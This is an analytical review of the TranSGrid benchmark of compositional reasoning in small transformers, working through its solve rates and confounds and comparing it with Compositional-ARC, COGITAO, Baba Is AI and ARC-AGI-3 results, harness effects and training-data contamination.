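Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch, with 0.96 million to 88.43 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models have. An encoder reads the two boards together as 36 symbols, each pairing a cell's start digit with its target digit. A decoder then writes the moves one at a time, giving the type of action and then its place. Changing how the boards were presented made little difference for the largest model, as long as training finished properly.

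The training set has 30 million items with reference sequences of one to nine random moves. Longer sequences are more common, with 4% of items at length 1 and 22% at length 9, because an even spread had produced lower scores at lengths 7 to 9. Each model trained for eight epochs.

The 12 combinations occur in training only by chance. Given how the program chose the moves, the three rotations above should appear in a row about 175 times in the 30 million sequences, counting every place on the board. The combination of five rotations probably doesn't appear at all.

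Qi and colleagues then tested the models on two sets of 4,800 items, both with reference lengths spread evenly from 1 to 12. The ordinary test contains new items made from random moves, as in training. For each item in the TranSGrid test, the program chose up to three of the 12 combinations, filled the remaining places with random moves and shuffled the order without breaking up any combination. The items are split evenly between zero, one, two and three combinations. Since every combination has at least three moves, items with *K* = 3 have at least nine. The TranSGrid test is also divided by length into an easy third (1 to 4 moves), a medium third (5 to 8) and a hard third (9 to 12).

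### Solve rates

The solve rate is the share of items for which the model's moves reach the target board. For the results in the table, each model generates one answer per item, choosing the most probable symbol at every step.

| Parameters (millions) | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 25.81% | 16.10% | 46.63% | 1.44% | 0.25% |
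| 1.89 | 35.79% | 18.10% | 48.94% | 4.88% | 0.50% |
| 7.45 | 61.85% | 26.83% | 64.56% | 12.88% | 3.06% |
| 11.13 | 71.27% | 32.06% | 71.13% | 19.69% | 5.38% |
| 44.29 | 73.90% | 37.73% | 78.13% | 27.94% | 7.13% |
| 59.00 | 78.33% | 50.40% | 92.06% | 45.00% | 14.13% |
| 88.43 | 79.63% | 55.31% | 95.94% | 54.25% | 15.75% |

Every model did worse on TranSGrid than on the ordinary test. The largest model solved 79.63% of the ordinary test, 55.31% of TranSGrid and 15.75% of TranSGrid's hard third. The 79.63% is better than it looks, because a quarter of the ordinary test's items have longer reference sequences than any in training. A model that solved every item within the training lengths and none of the longer ones would score 75%.

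The smallest models learned very little that helped on TranSGrid. Half of the easy third consists of one or two random moves, with no combination. A model that solved all of those and nothing else would score 50% there, slightly more than either of the two smallest models did.

Larger models did better throughout, and depth seems to have mattered more than size alone. Increasing the parameters from 11.13 million to 44.29 million without adding layers raised the TranSGrid score by less than six points. Adding two layers each to the encoder and decoder, which brought the total to 59 million parameters, raised it by almost 13 more. These are single training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. Extra layers may help a network keep track of several interacting moves before it writes the first one, which would explain the difference.

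Qi and colleagues also counted an item as solved if any of a model's eight most promising answers worked. This raised the largest model's score from 55.31% to 61.60% on TranSGrid and from 15.75% to 21.25% on the hard third. Its score on the ordinary test rose by only half a point.

### The gap within the training lengths

The medium third of TranSGrid has five to eight moves per item, and training included more than 17 million items of those lengths. The largest model still solved only 54.25% of the medium items.

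For comparison, Qi and colleagues had a separate development set of 2,700 random items, 300 at each length from one to nine. The largest model solved 97.70% of these, missing about 62. Even if all 62 were among the 1,200 items with five to eight moves, it would have solved almost 95% of those. The gap between random items and TranSGrid items is therefore at least 40 points at lengths that training covered thoroughly, so length alone can't explain it.

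Qi and colleagues also compared the models' performance on the ordinary test and TranSGrid at each length. The gap was largest at short lengths for smaller models and at longer lengths for larger ones, but every model had a substantial gap within the training range. Beyond nine moves, the gap narrowed because the models began to fail on the ordinary test as well.

The built-in combinations seem to cause much of the difficulty. Every model solved fewer than 40% of the items with two combinations, although about 86% of those items have only six to eight moves and just 10.8% have more than nine. By the same worst-case calculation as before, the largest model must have solved at least 93% of the random items with six to eight moves.

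Solve rates also fell substantially from concealment level 1 to level 2. The share of items with more than nine moves fell slightly, from 6.2% to 5.7%, so the drop didn't come from more items beyond the training range. It is less clear how much of the drop came from concealment itself, because level 2 excludes all items with one to three moves.

The three measures tend to rise together, since a longer sequence allows more combinations and more ways for its moves to be hidden. To separate their effects, Qi and colleagues also tested two simplified variants, one in which the moves barely interact and one in which the model receives all but the last move of the solution.

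## Putting the simplifications back: results and limits

Qi and colleagues test two variants: Decoupled, in which the moves barely interact, and TranSGrid (SCAN), which supplies all but the last move. They report that solve rates in both return roughly to the level of the ordinary test, and they conclude that existing benchmarks leave out inductive reasoning, abductive reasoning or both. The return is clear for Decoupled but doubtful for TranSGrid (SCAN), and the results could have other explanations.

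### Scores on the two variants

For Decoupled, Qi and colleagues kept the start boards and the number of items at each length but chose moves that act on separate parts of the board. For example, one move might rotate the block in the top left corner while another shifts the bottom row. Because these moves share no cells, neither can hide the other, and their order doesn't matter. They changed only the items with up to nine moves, the longest length in training. The 1,200 items with 10 to 12 moves are the same as in TranSGrid.

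The SCAN variant uses the original items. If the reference sequence has three overlapping rotations, the model gets the start board, the target board and the first two rotations, and has to produce the third. The decoder continues from the given moves as if it had generated them.

The scores below are for one answer per item.

| Parameters (millions) | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Decoupled | SCAN variant |
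| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 25.81% | 16.10% | 23.23% | 32.69% |
| 1.89 | 35.79% | 18.10% | 26.54% | 37.90% |
| 7.45 | 61.85% | 26.83% | 70.79% | 45.21% |
| 11.13 | 71.27% | 32.06% | 74.90% | 53.02% |
| 44.29 | 73.90% | 37.73% | 75.90% | 60.79% |
| 59.00 | 78.33% | 50.40% | 77.96% | 62.31% |
| 88.43 | 79.63% | 55.31% | 78.42% | 65.29% |

On Decoupled, the five larger models scored above their ordinary test level or within about a point of it. The largest model fell 1.2 points short, which could easily be chance with 4,800 items in each set. The 1.89-million-parameter model recovered only about half of what it had lost on TranSGrid.

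The SCAN variant shows the opposite pattern. The two smallest models beat their ordinary test scores, while the five larger ones scored 13 to 18 points below theirs. The largest model recovered 10 of the 24 points it had lost.

The case for a return to the test level therefore depends on the scores for eight answers per item.

| Parameters (millions) | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Decoupled | SCAN variant |
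| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 36.38% | 20.25% | 46.77% | 62.00% |
| 1.89 | 51.54% | 23.77% | 58.37% | 69.65% |
| 7.45 | 64.12% | 33.02% | 73.06% | 73.62% |
| 11.13 | 72.50% | 40.85% | 76.00% | 74.73% |
| 44.29 | 75.15% | 47.90% | 76.98% | 72.81% |
| 59.00 | 78.90% | 58.56% | 79.04% | 72.85% |
| 88.43 | 80.17% | 61.60% | 79.87% | 78.35% |

By this measure the largest model comes within two points of its test score on the SCAN variant. But allowing eight answers helps far more when only one move is missing, because eight guesses can cover about 9% of the 86 possible moves but practically none of the possible nine-move sequences. This probably explains how the smallest model went from 32.69% to 62.00%, well above its ordinary test score. Single-answer scores are the fairer comparison, and on those the larger models did not return to their test level.

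### The 75% mark

A model that solved every item of a trained length and nothing longer would score 75% on TranSGrid and both variants, as on the ordinary test. A score near 75% can therefore mean that the model was almost perfect on the lengths it was trained on.

For Decoupled, the published scores are enough to work out how near to perfect the largest model came:

1. It solved 78.42% of 4,800 items, or 3,764.
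2. Only 3,600 items have a trained length, so at least 164 of the solved items were longer.
3. The longer items are the same as in TranSGrid. There, the model solved 252 items with 9 to 12 moves, so it solved at most 252 with 10 to 12.
4. It therefore solved between 3,512 and 3,600 of the Decoupled items with trained lengths, or 97.6% to 100%.

The same steps give 67% to 69% for TranSGrid items of trained lengths. Separating the moves therefore raised the score by about 31 points on the items it changed, compared with 23 points overall. Here the 75% mark works in favor of Qi and colleagues, because their headline figure understates the effect.

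It also weakens the comparison with the ordinary test. The largest model solved 97.70% of the random development items, all of trained lengths. When a model scores close to 100% on two sets of items, we cannot tell from its scores whether one set is much easier than the other. The 7.45-million-parameter model is more informative because it scored further below 100%. It must have solved at least 93% of the Decoupled items of trained lengths, but at most 82.5% of the ordinary test items of those lengths.

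So separating the moves undid the effect of the 12 built-in combinations and also made the task easier than the ordinary test, where random moves also overlap and interact. Reporting separate scores for each length from 1 to 9, on every version of the test, would show how far this holds for the other models.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that length, combinations and concealment tend to increase together. The other objections below are inferences from the design and the scores, supported in places by experiments on other tasks. They do not come from Qi and colleagues or from a published critique.

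### Separate moves are also visible moves

Qi and colleagues built Decoupled to reduce the inductive demand, the need to learn how moves combine. But moves that don't overlap are easy to see, so Decoupled also reduces the abductive demand.

Their own concealment score shows how much. If a nine-move item is made of three combinations in different places, each rearranging four cells, the two boards will differ in about 11 cells (slightly fewer than 12, because some digits are the same). Typically, 1.7 random moves would change that many cells, so the item scores about 0.66, which is level 4 of 5.

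If the nine moves are instead chosen so that they never overlap, they must all be block rotations, because every move affects at least four cells and the board has only 36. The blocks must then tile the board, which is possible in only one way. About 32 cells will differ, and the concealment score drops to about 0.01. A solver can see from each block alone which way it turned. If the separation is this strict, nine-move items differ only in whether each block turns clockwise or counterclockwise, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Qi and colleagues describe the aim as minimizing interference, so the moves in some items may overlap slightly, but the board leaves little room for other arrangements at this length.

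The order of the moves also stops mattering, which makes the search much easier. In *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, Takano (2021) trained networks only on random scrambles of a puzzle. For the Rubik's Cube, the solver had to keep at least 128 candidate paths to solve all 1,000 test cases. For Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button switches a light and its neighbours on or off, it solved all 500 by following only the single best path. The buttons' effects overlap and often cancel, but the order of pressing makes no difference, and Takano describes the puzzle as essentially pattern recognition. This suggests that much of TranSGrid's difficulty may come from order rather than overlap.

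Decoupled kept the start boards and the distribution of lengths, so the improvement cannot come from shorter sequences. This supports the claim that productivity alone doesn't explain TranSGrid's difficulty, but the design doesn't isolate induction.

An experiment could separate the effect of interaction between moves from that of concealment by holding visibility constant. Four separate block rotations change about 14 cells on average, and four random moves change about 19. A program could generate many overlapping four-move sequences, keep those that change exactly 14 cells, and compare them with separate moves that also change 14. If the overlapping sequences were still harder, interaction would matter apart from concealment.

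### One missing move is not a SCAN command

A SCAN command specifies every action the network must produce. In TranSGrid's SCAN variant, the model has to produce one move that the input doesn't contain, so it still has to search, but only one step deep. Qi and colleagues therefore describe the goal as "largely" action-explicit.

The model also has to keep track of a changing board, which SCAN never requires. To find the last of nine moves this way, it must work out what the first eight did and compare the result with the target. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why this is awkward for a transformer. Each new state depends on the one before, but information can only move up through a fixed number of layers, so depth limits how many updates the network can carry out one after another.

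Networks can sometimes take a shortcut by merging several updates into one. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. It found signs that some models combined rearrangements instead of applying them one by one. TranSGrid's moves are also rearrangements, but of 36 cells.

Difficulty with tracking would explain why the largest model did worse on the SCAN variant, which supplied all but one move, than on random development items, where it had to find every move. It solved nearly 98% of the random items. On the SCAN variant it solved 3,134 items in total, so it solved at most 87% of the 3,600 with trained lengths. When the model writes its own answer, it can choose a route it is able to follow, but in the SCAN variant it has to follow a route that the program chose, often through combinations that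 were rare in training.

Even the improvement over TranSGrid has more than one explanation. Occasional errors add up over a nine-move answer, as they do over SCAN's long answers, so supplying eight of the moves would help even if the model had no particular trouble with abduction.

Length interferes here too. No training answer has more than nine moves, so after nine moves the network has only learned to stop. On items with 10 to 12 moves, the variant supplies at least nine and then requires another. As with SCAN's length split, the network may then write the end marker whether or not it could otherwise produce the right move.

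In defence of the variant, Qi and colleagues can point out that it improved every model's score under both ways of counting, without changing the boards. Supplying part of a solution plainly makes the task easier. Three further tests would help to show why:

- Supply none of the moves, then one, then two, and so on. If errors simply accumulate, the score should rise gradually with each move supplied.
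- Supply the board that results from the first moves, in place of the moves themselves. A near-perfect score would mean that most failures on the SCAN variant come from losing track of the board.
- Supply the start board and the complete list of moves, and ask for the final board. This would come much closer to SCAN, because the model would only have to carry out instructions.

SCAN has both simplifications and is still hard for many networks. The ordinary transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 scored 0.7% on SCAN's "jump" split, where the training data contains almost no evidence of how one word combines with others. TranSGrid's training data includes every move in every position. In this respect, its ordinary test resembles SCAN's random split, on which networks have scored nearly 100% since 2018.

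The experiment therefore shows that interacting moves and an unstated solution can make new combinations of well-practised moves hard. It does not show that the absence of these features makes SCAN's other splits easy. To connect this result to SCAN, one could train a model on data where counterclockwise rotations appear only as one-move items, then test it on longer sequences that include them, with and without interaction between moves.

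### Rare combinations in the training data

The built-in combinations occurred in the random training sequences only by chance, and at least one probably never occurred. A model that has seen almost no examples of a combination has little to infer a rule from, so its failure may reflect the data more than its ability to learn rules.

Shifts like this can make models fail badly. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained Google's pretrained language model BERT on small logic problems. Each problem gave facts and rules such as "If smart, evil", and asked whether a statement followed from them. One program chose the facts and rules at random, then worked out which statements were true. Another chose the true statements first, then wrote rules to fit them. Both programs could generate every problem in the set, but with different probabilities.

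On problems that need six steps of reasoning, BERT trained on problems from the first program scored 95.5% on new problems from that program and 57.3% on problems from the second. Guessing would give about 50%. Training on both kinds raised the score on the mixture to 95.6%, but the score fell to 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed version of the second program. Zhang and colleagues showed that the network was large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand, which let it solve every problem of up to ten steps. They concluded that the trained network had learned statistical patterns rather than how to solve the problems. For example, a statement is more likely to follow when a problem has more rules.

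This precedent partly supports Qi and colleagues. The rules of logic were the same for both programs, and the effects of TranSGrid's moves are the same in every test, so a model with a fully general method should handle either kind of item. A failure can reflect both a shift in the data and a gap in reasoning, but it doesn't show which kind of reasoning is missing or whether a broader training set would have supplied it.

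The Decoupled results provide a better reply. Nine rotations that tile the board should almost never occur in the random training sequences, yet the largest model solved almost all the Decoupled items of trained lengths. An unfamiliar arrangement of moves is therefore not enough to cause failure. The cause must be something more specific about the built-in combinations, such as how hard it is to tell which moves they contain.

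To test the role of the data directly, one could add six of the 12 combinations to training, without enlarging the training set, and test all 12. If models improved only on the six added combinations, that would suggest they learn each combination separately. If they also improved on the other six, the original data was probably too narrow to teach the general principle, much as SCAN has too few verbs. If they improved on neither group, the objection about data would be much weaker.

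### Length, combinations and concealment

Solve rates fall as *K*, the number of built-in combinations, goes up, but items with a higher *K* are also longer.

| Combinations (*K*) | Average reference length | Items longer than any in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 10.5 | 75.5% |

Two-thirds of the items without a combination have only one or two moves, while those with three combinations have at least nine. A plot of solve rate against *K* will therefore slope down even if combinations make no difference.

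Qi and colleagues can answer the simplest form of this objection with two results that length alone can't explain. They found a gap at equal lengths, and scores were low on items with two combinations, most of which fall within the range of lengths seen in training.

The effect of combinations is harder to separate from that of concealment, because the combinations were chosen for changes that partly cancel. A new set of nine-move items, with equal numbers containing zero, one, two and three combinations, would remove the effect of length. (The present set has 35, 28, 43 and 294.) For the new set, a program could search for random sequences that change as few cells as three combinations do. If models did equally badly on both kinds of item, concealment would be the main obstacle, and knowledge of particular combinations would matter less.

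### Search and model size

Takano's Rubik's Cube solver suggests another explanation for the low scores, that the models had too little help with search. The cube's moves interact heavily, and Takano's network was trained only on random scrambles, though about 2 billion of them. It learned to predict the last scrambling move from the current position. To solve a cube, a program undoes the predicted move, feeds the network the new position and repeats, keeping the most promising paths. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025) applies a similar combination of random scrambles and search to larger cubes.

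The comparison is inexact because a cube has one fixed goal and 12 possible moves, while TranSGrid has a new target for each item and 86 moves. More importantly, Takano's program works out each new position, so the network never has to track the cube's state. Qi and colleagues' decoder receives only the original two boards and must track every change internally.

They can reply that allowing eight answers raised the largest model's TranSGrid score by only six points. But eight answers is a narrow search, and the model wasn't shown the updated board after each move. A fuller test would train a network to choose one move at a time from the current and target boards, let a program carry out each move, and keep 128 or more paths. If this setup solved most items of the lengths used in training, the original models would seem to have lacked search and a reliable record of the board more than knowledge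 of how moves combine.

Models might still fail on longer items. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) studied models that find shortest paths on maps. Extra computation at test time improved performance but could not fix failures on longer paths. The paper also found that training data coverage determined the limits of what models could do, which is another reason to vary TranSGrid's training set.

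Finally, the study covers only small models without pretraining. The gap between the ordinary test and TranSGrid widened from 10 points for the smallest model to 39 for the 11.13-million-parameter model, then narrowed to 24 for the largest. Every model had a gap, which is the study's best evidence that the problem isn't limited to one size. But the gap was shrinking at the top of the range, and the two largest models were also the deepest, so the results give no reason to expect the same gap in a much larger network.

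Training deeper models several times from different random starting points would show whether the gap keeps shrinking. Pretrained models would need a different set-up, with the rules in the prompt. They should also be allowed to write out the board after each move, since a model that fails without this may only be losing track of the digits.

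## Larger models on tasks where the solution or the goal is not stated

Qi and colleagues tested TranSGrid only on small networks trained from scratch. Other researchers have tested large pretrained models on tasks that also leave out something a SCAN command supplies. In Compositional-ARC and in one version of COGITAO, a model has to infer rules from a few examples. In Baba Is AI, it has to work out which actions to take, and those actions can change the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so a model has to discover the goal as well. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and above 97% in November, though part of that rise was due to changes in the software around the models.

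### Rules to infer from examples

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can combine three rules after seeing them only separately and in pairs. Each puzzle uses 10-by-10 grids with one or two coloured objects. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape rotate clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects with a certain neighbour grow to the left. The puzzle doesn't state these rules, so the model has to infer them from 12 before-and-after examples, two for each rule and two for each pair of rules. It then has to draw the result for an object to which all three rules apply.

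For comparison, Mondorf and colleagues also gave models three examples of the full combination instead of the 12.

| Model | Three examples of the full combination | Examples of single rules and pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model specialized for grid puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with extra training at test time | not tested | 78.2% |
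| 5.7-million-parameter network with meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The general-purpose models almost never combined all three rules correctly. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, applied only one rule in over 30% of its errors, although the examples of rule pairs show that rules can apply together.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with combining rules. The models read each grid as rows of digits, which makes positions hard to follow. Even with three examples of the full combination, GPT-4o drew the right shape 57% of the time but got the whole grid right only 22%. Adding a picture lowered its score further and also lowered Gemini's. o3-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

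The successful models had been trained on similar puzzles. The small network used Lake and Baroni's meta-learning method and trained on nearly 83,000 puzzles with other combinations of transformations. It averaged 86.7% over four ways of splitting the data, but only 21.0% without the examples of pairs. The specialized model, from the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize competition, did well only after further training on the examples that came with the test puzzles. It also searched through several candidate answers before choosing one.

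#### Is Compositional-ARC action-explicit?

Qi and colleagues classify Compositional-ARC as a task whose input already specifies the actions and their order. The final grid in a puzzle doesn't state any actions, but once a solver knows that green objects move right, the color green works much like a word in a SCAN command. The solver has no target to reach and no sequence to search for, so the classification is right about that part of the task.

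It is wrong about the order of the transformations. Extending a horizontal bar of three cells to the left and then rotating it gives a bar of four cells, but rotating it first and then extending it to the left gives a block of six. The final grid doesn't show which transformation comes first, so a solver has to learn this from the examples of pairs. That may be one reason the small network did so badly without them.

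The label also leaves out the main difficulty, which is learning the rules from 12 examples, or induction in Peirce's sense. Compositional-ARC is still consistent with the broader claim that existing tasks leave out induction, abduction or both, because it leaves out the search for a solution.

#### COGITAO

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 transformations, such as rotating, cropping and duplicating an object, any of which can follow any other. Their order matters, and some, such as cropping, are irreversible. In the main experiments, the input names the transformations in order, so the solution is stated, as in SCAN. Networks with about a million parameters got up to 81% of new grids right when they had been trained on the same pair of transformations, but none averaged above 0.1% on new pairs of familiar transformations.

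A smaller experiment with large language models comes closer to withholding the rules. Each prompt had five examples and a new grid. Some prompts named the transformations ("translate_up"), while others used codes ("t1") whose meaning the model had to work out from the examples. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 50.

| What the model had to apply | o3, names | o3, codes | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes |
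| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pair shown in the examples | 19 | 13 | 39 | 28 |
| A new pair, after examples of singles and pairs | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| A new pair, after examples of pairs only | 0 | 1 | 11 | 4 (of 49) |
| A longer new combination | 6 | 13 | 24 | 15 |

New combinations were much harder than familiar ones, even with the names given. Longer combinations were no harder than new pairs, which is more evidence that length isn't the main problem, though each test had only 50 prompts. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report that nearly all the models did better with names than with codes. On new combinations, Gemini 3 Pro solved 49 with names and 37 with codes, but o3 solved 10 with names and 22 with codes.

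Missing information could explain some of the errors. The name "rotate90" doesn't give a direction, and five examples may not be enough to determine what every transformation does. When codes replace the names and every example combines two transformations, a model also has to infer which part of each change belongs to which code. Familiar names, on the other hand, could prevent some errors, since a pretrained model has already learned what "translate" means.

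Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models infer rules from grids very well, at least on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from 2025. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the result for a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't hold back particular combinations, so these scores don't show how the models would do on Compositional-ARC or COGITAO, though they may not fail as GPT-4o did.

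### Rules that the solver can change

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are words on blocks that the player can push. If three blocks in a row read FLAG IS WIN, touching the flag wins the level. Pushing one of them out of line cancels the rule, and replacing FLAG with WALL makes the walls the goal. One action can therefore change what later actions do, whereas a TranSGrid rotation always rearranges a block of cells the same way.

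Cloos and colleagues based the 2024 benchmark Baba Is AI on this game. A model has to create, break and combine rules to reach a goal, so its actions interact and the solution is not stated. Failure is hard to interpret because, as Qi and colleagues object, a model may misread the picture. Describing each level in text, with the position of every block, would remove much of this problem. Success is also hard to interpret because the game came out in 2019 and walkthroughs are easy to find online, so a pretrained model may already know how the word blocks work.

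### A goal to discover

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) uses newly designed games to reduce this advantage. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes win it, and later ones require the player to combine lessons from earlier levels.

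People solved every game in the foundation's tests, though not everyone necessarily solved them all. Most games take a person a few minutes.

#### What the score measures

The score combines success with efficiency. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that a model loses credit quadratically if it takes more actions than a person playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the model earns (20/40)² = 25% of the credit for that level. A model that finished every level with three times the baseline number of actions would score about 11%.

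A low score can therefore come from slow exploration as well as from failure to understand a game. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 118 of the 183 levels in the public games, or 64%, but scored 50.2%.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length or use tools to simulate thousands of moves without losing credit. A high score can therefore result from extensive search outside the game.

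#### Memory between moves

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for its own tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Histories grow quickly because each picture of the board has 4,096 cells. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games roughly tripled. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

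ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every model to keep comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By September it was publishing results from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with Standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

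| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

More reasoning partly made up for lost memory. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort setting from medium up.

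The ranking of models also depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads under Standard conditions and GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall. The higher scores are the better guide to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, and making a model reconstruct its plan each time also tests its memory.

#### Games written as programs

Other teams gave models much more help. The Schema harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe, has the model do the following:

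1. Decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. Compare the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and correct it.
4. Plan a route to the presumed goal inside the program, then try it in the game.

With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test of the model on the same games. The 95.35% is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The system in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, which also builds a model of each game and adds a long-term memory, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 85.1%. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 30% to 100% inside another system.

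None of this changed the models, so Sol's original low score was poor evidence that it couldn't infer rules and goals. The results also add to the suspicion that TranSGrid's low scores partly reflect poor tracking and a lack of search, since the programs help with both. The results don't show how much each kind of help contributed.

Newer models do some of this work without a special harness. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's rules in its own compact notation and used it to track the board and plan ahead. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

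The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed these results. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and notes that little is known about how the system works. One could test robustness by swapping the colours and keys in a game that a model has solved, then giving it the game afresh. A model that had worked out the rules should do equally well, whereas Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network did much worse with some colours than with others.

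High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also limited to certain models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Being able to infer a rule from examples that someone else chose is apparently not enough to work out what to do in a game, although differences in memory or test software could account for part of the gap.

### Unknown training exposure

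SCAN's designers chose exactly which commands a network would see in training. Outsiders don't know what the leading pretrained models saw in training, so they can't tell which combinations are new to those models. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained their own small networks for this reason.

Keeping the test items secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't stop a developer from training on similar items. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process, which can produce millions of puzzles. The hidden puzzles may then be so similar to the practice puzzles that the model has little left to work out.

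The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles, although the prompt presented grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of training on millions of invented puzzles, since the original ones have been public since 2019.

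For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. This check limits how much a system can learn about one ARC-AGI-3 game from another, but a developer could still generate thousands of other games for practice.

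The games also vary in how well they are hidden. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, so the teams behind Schema and similar systems could adjust their software to them. ARC Prize uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models. If a test runs on a company's own servers, that company is exposed to the games. The last 55 are for a competition whose winning programs can run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. A leak of the test games is unlikely to explain that score, though practice on similar games could have contributed.
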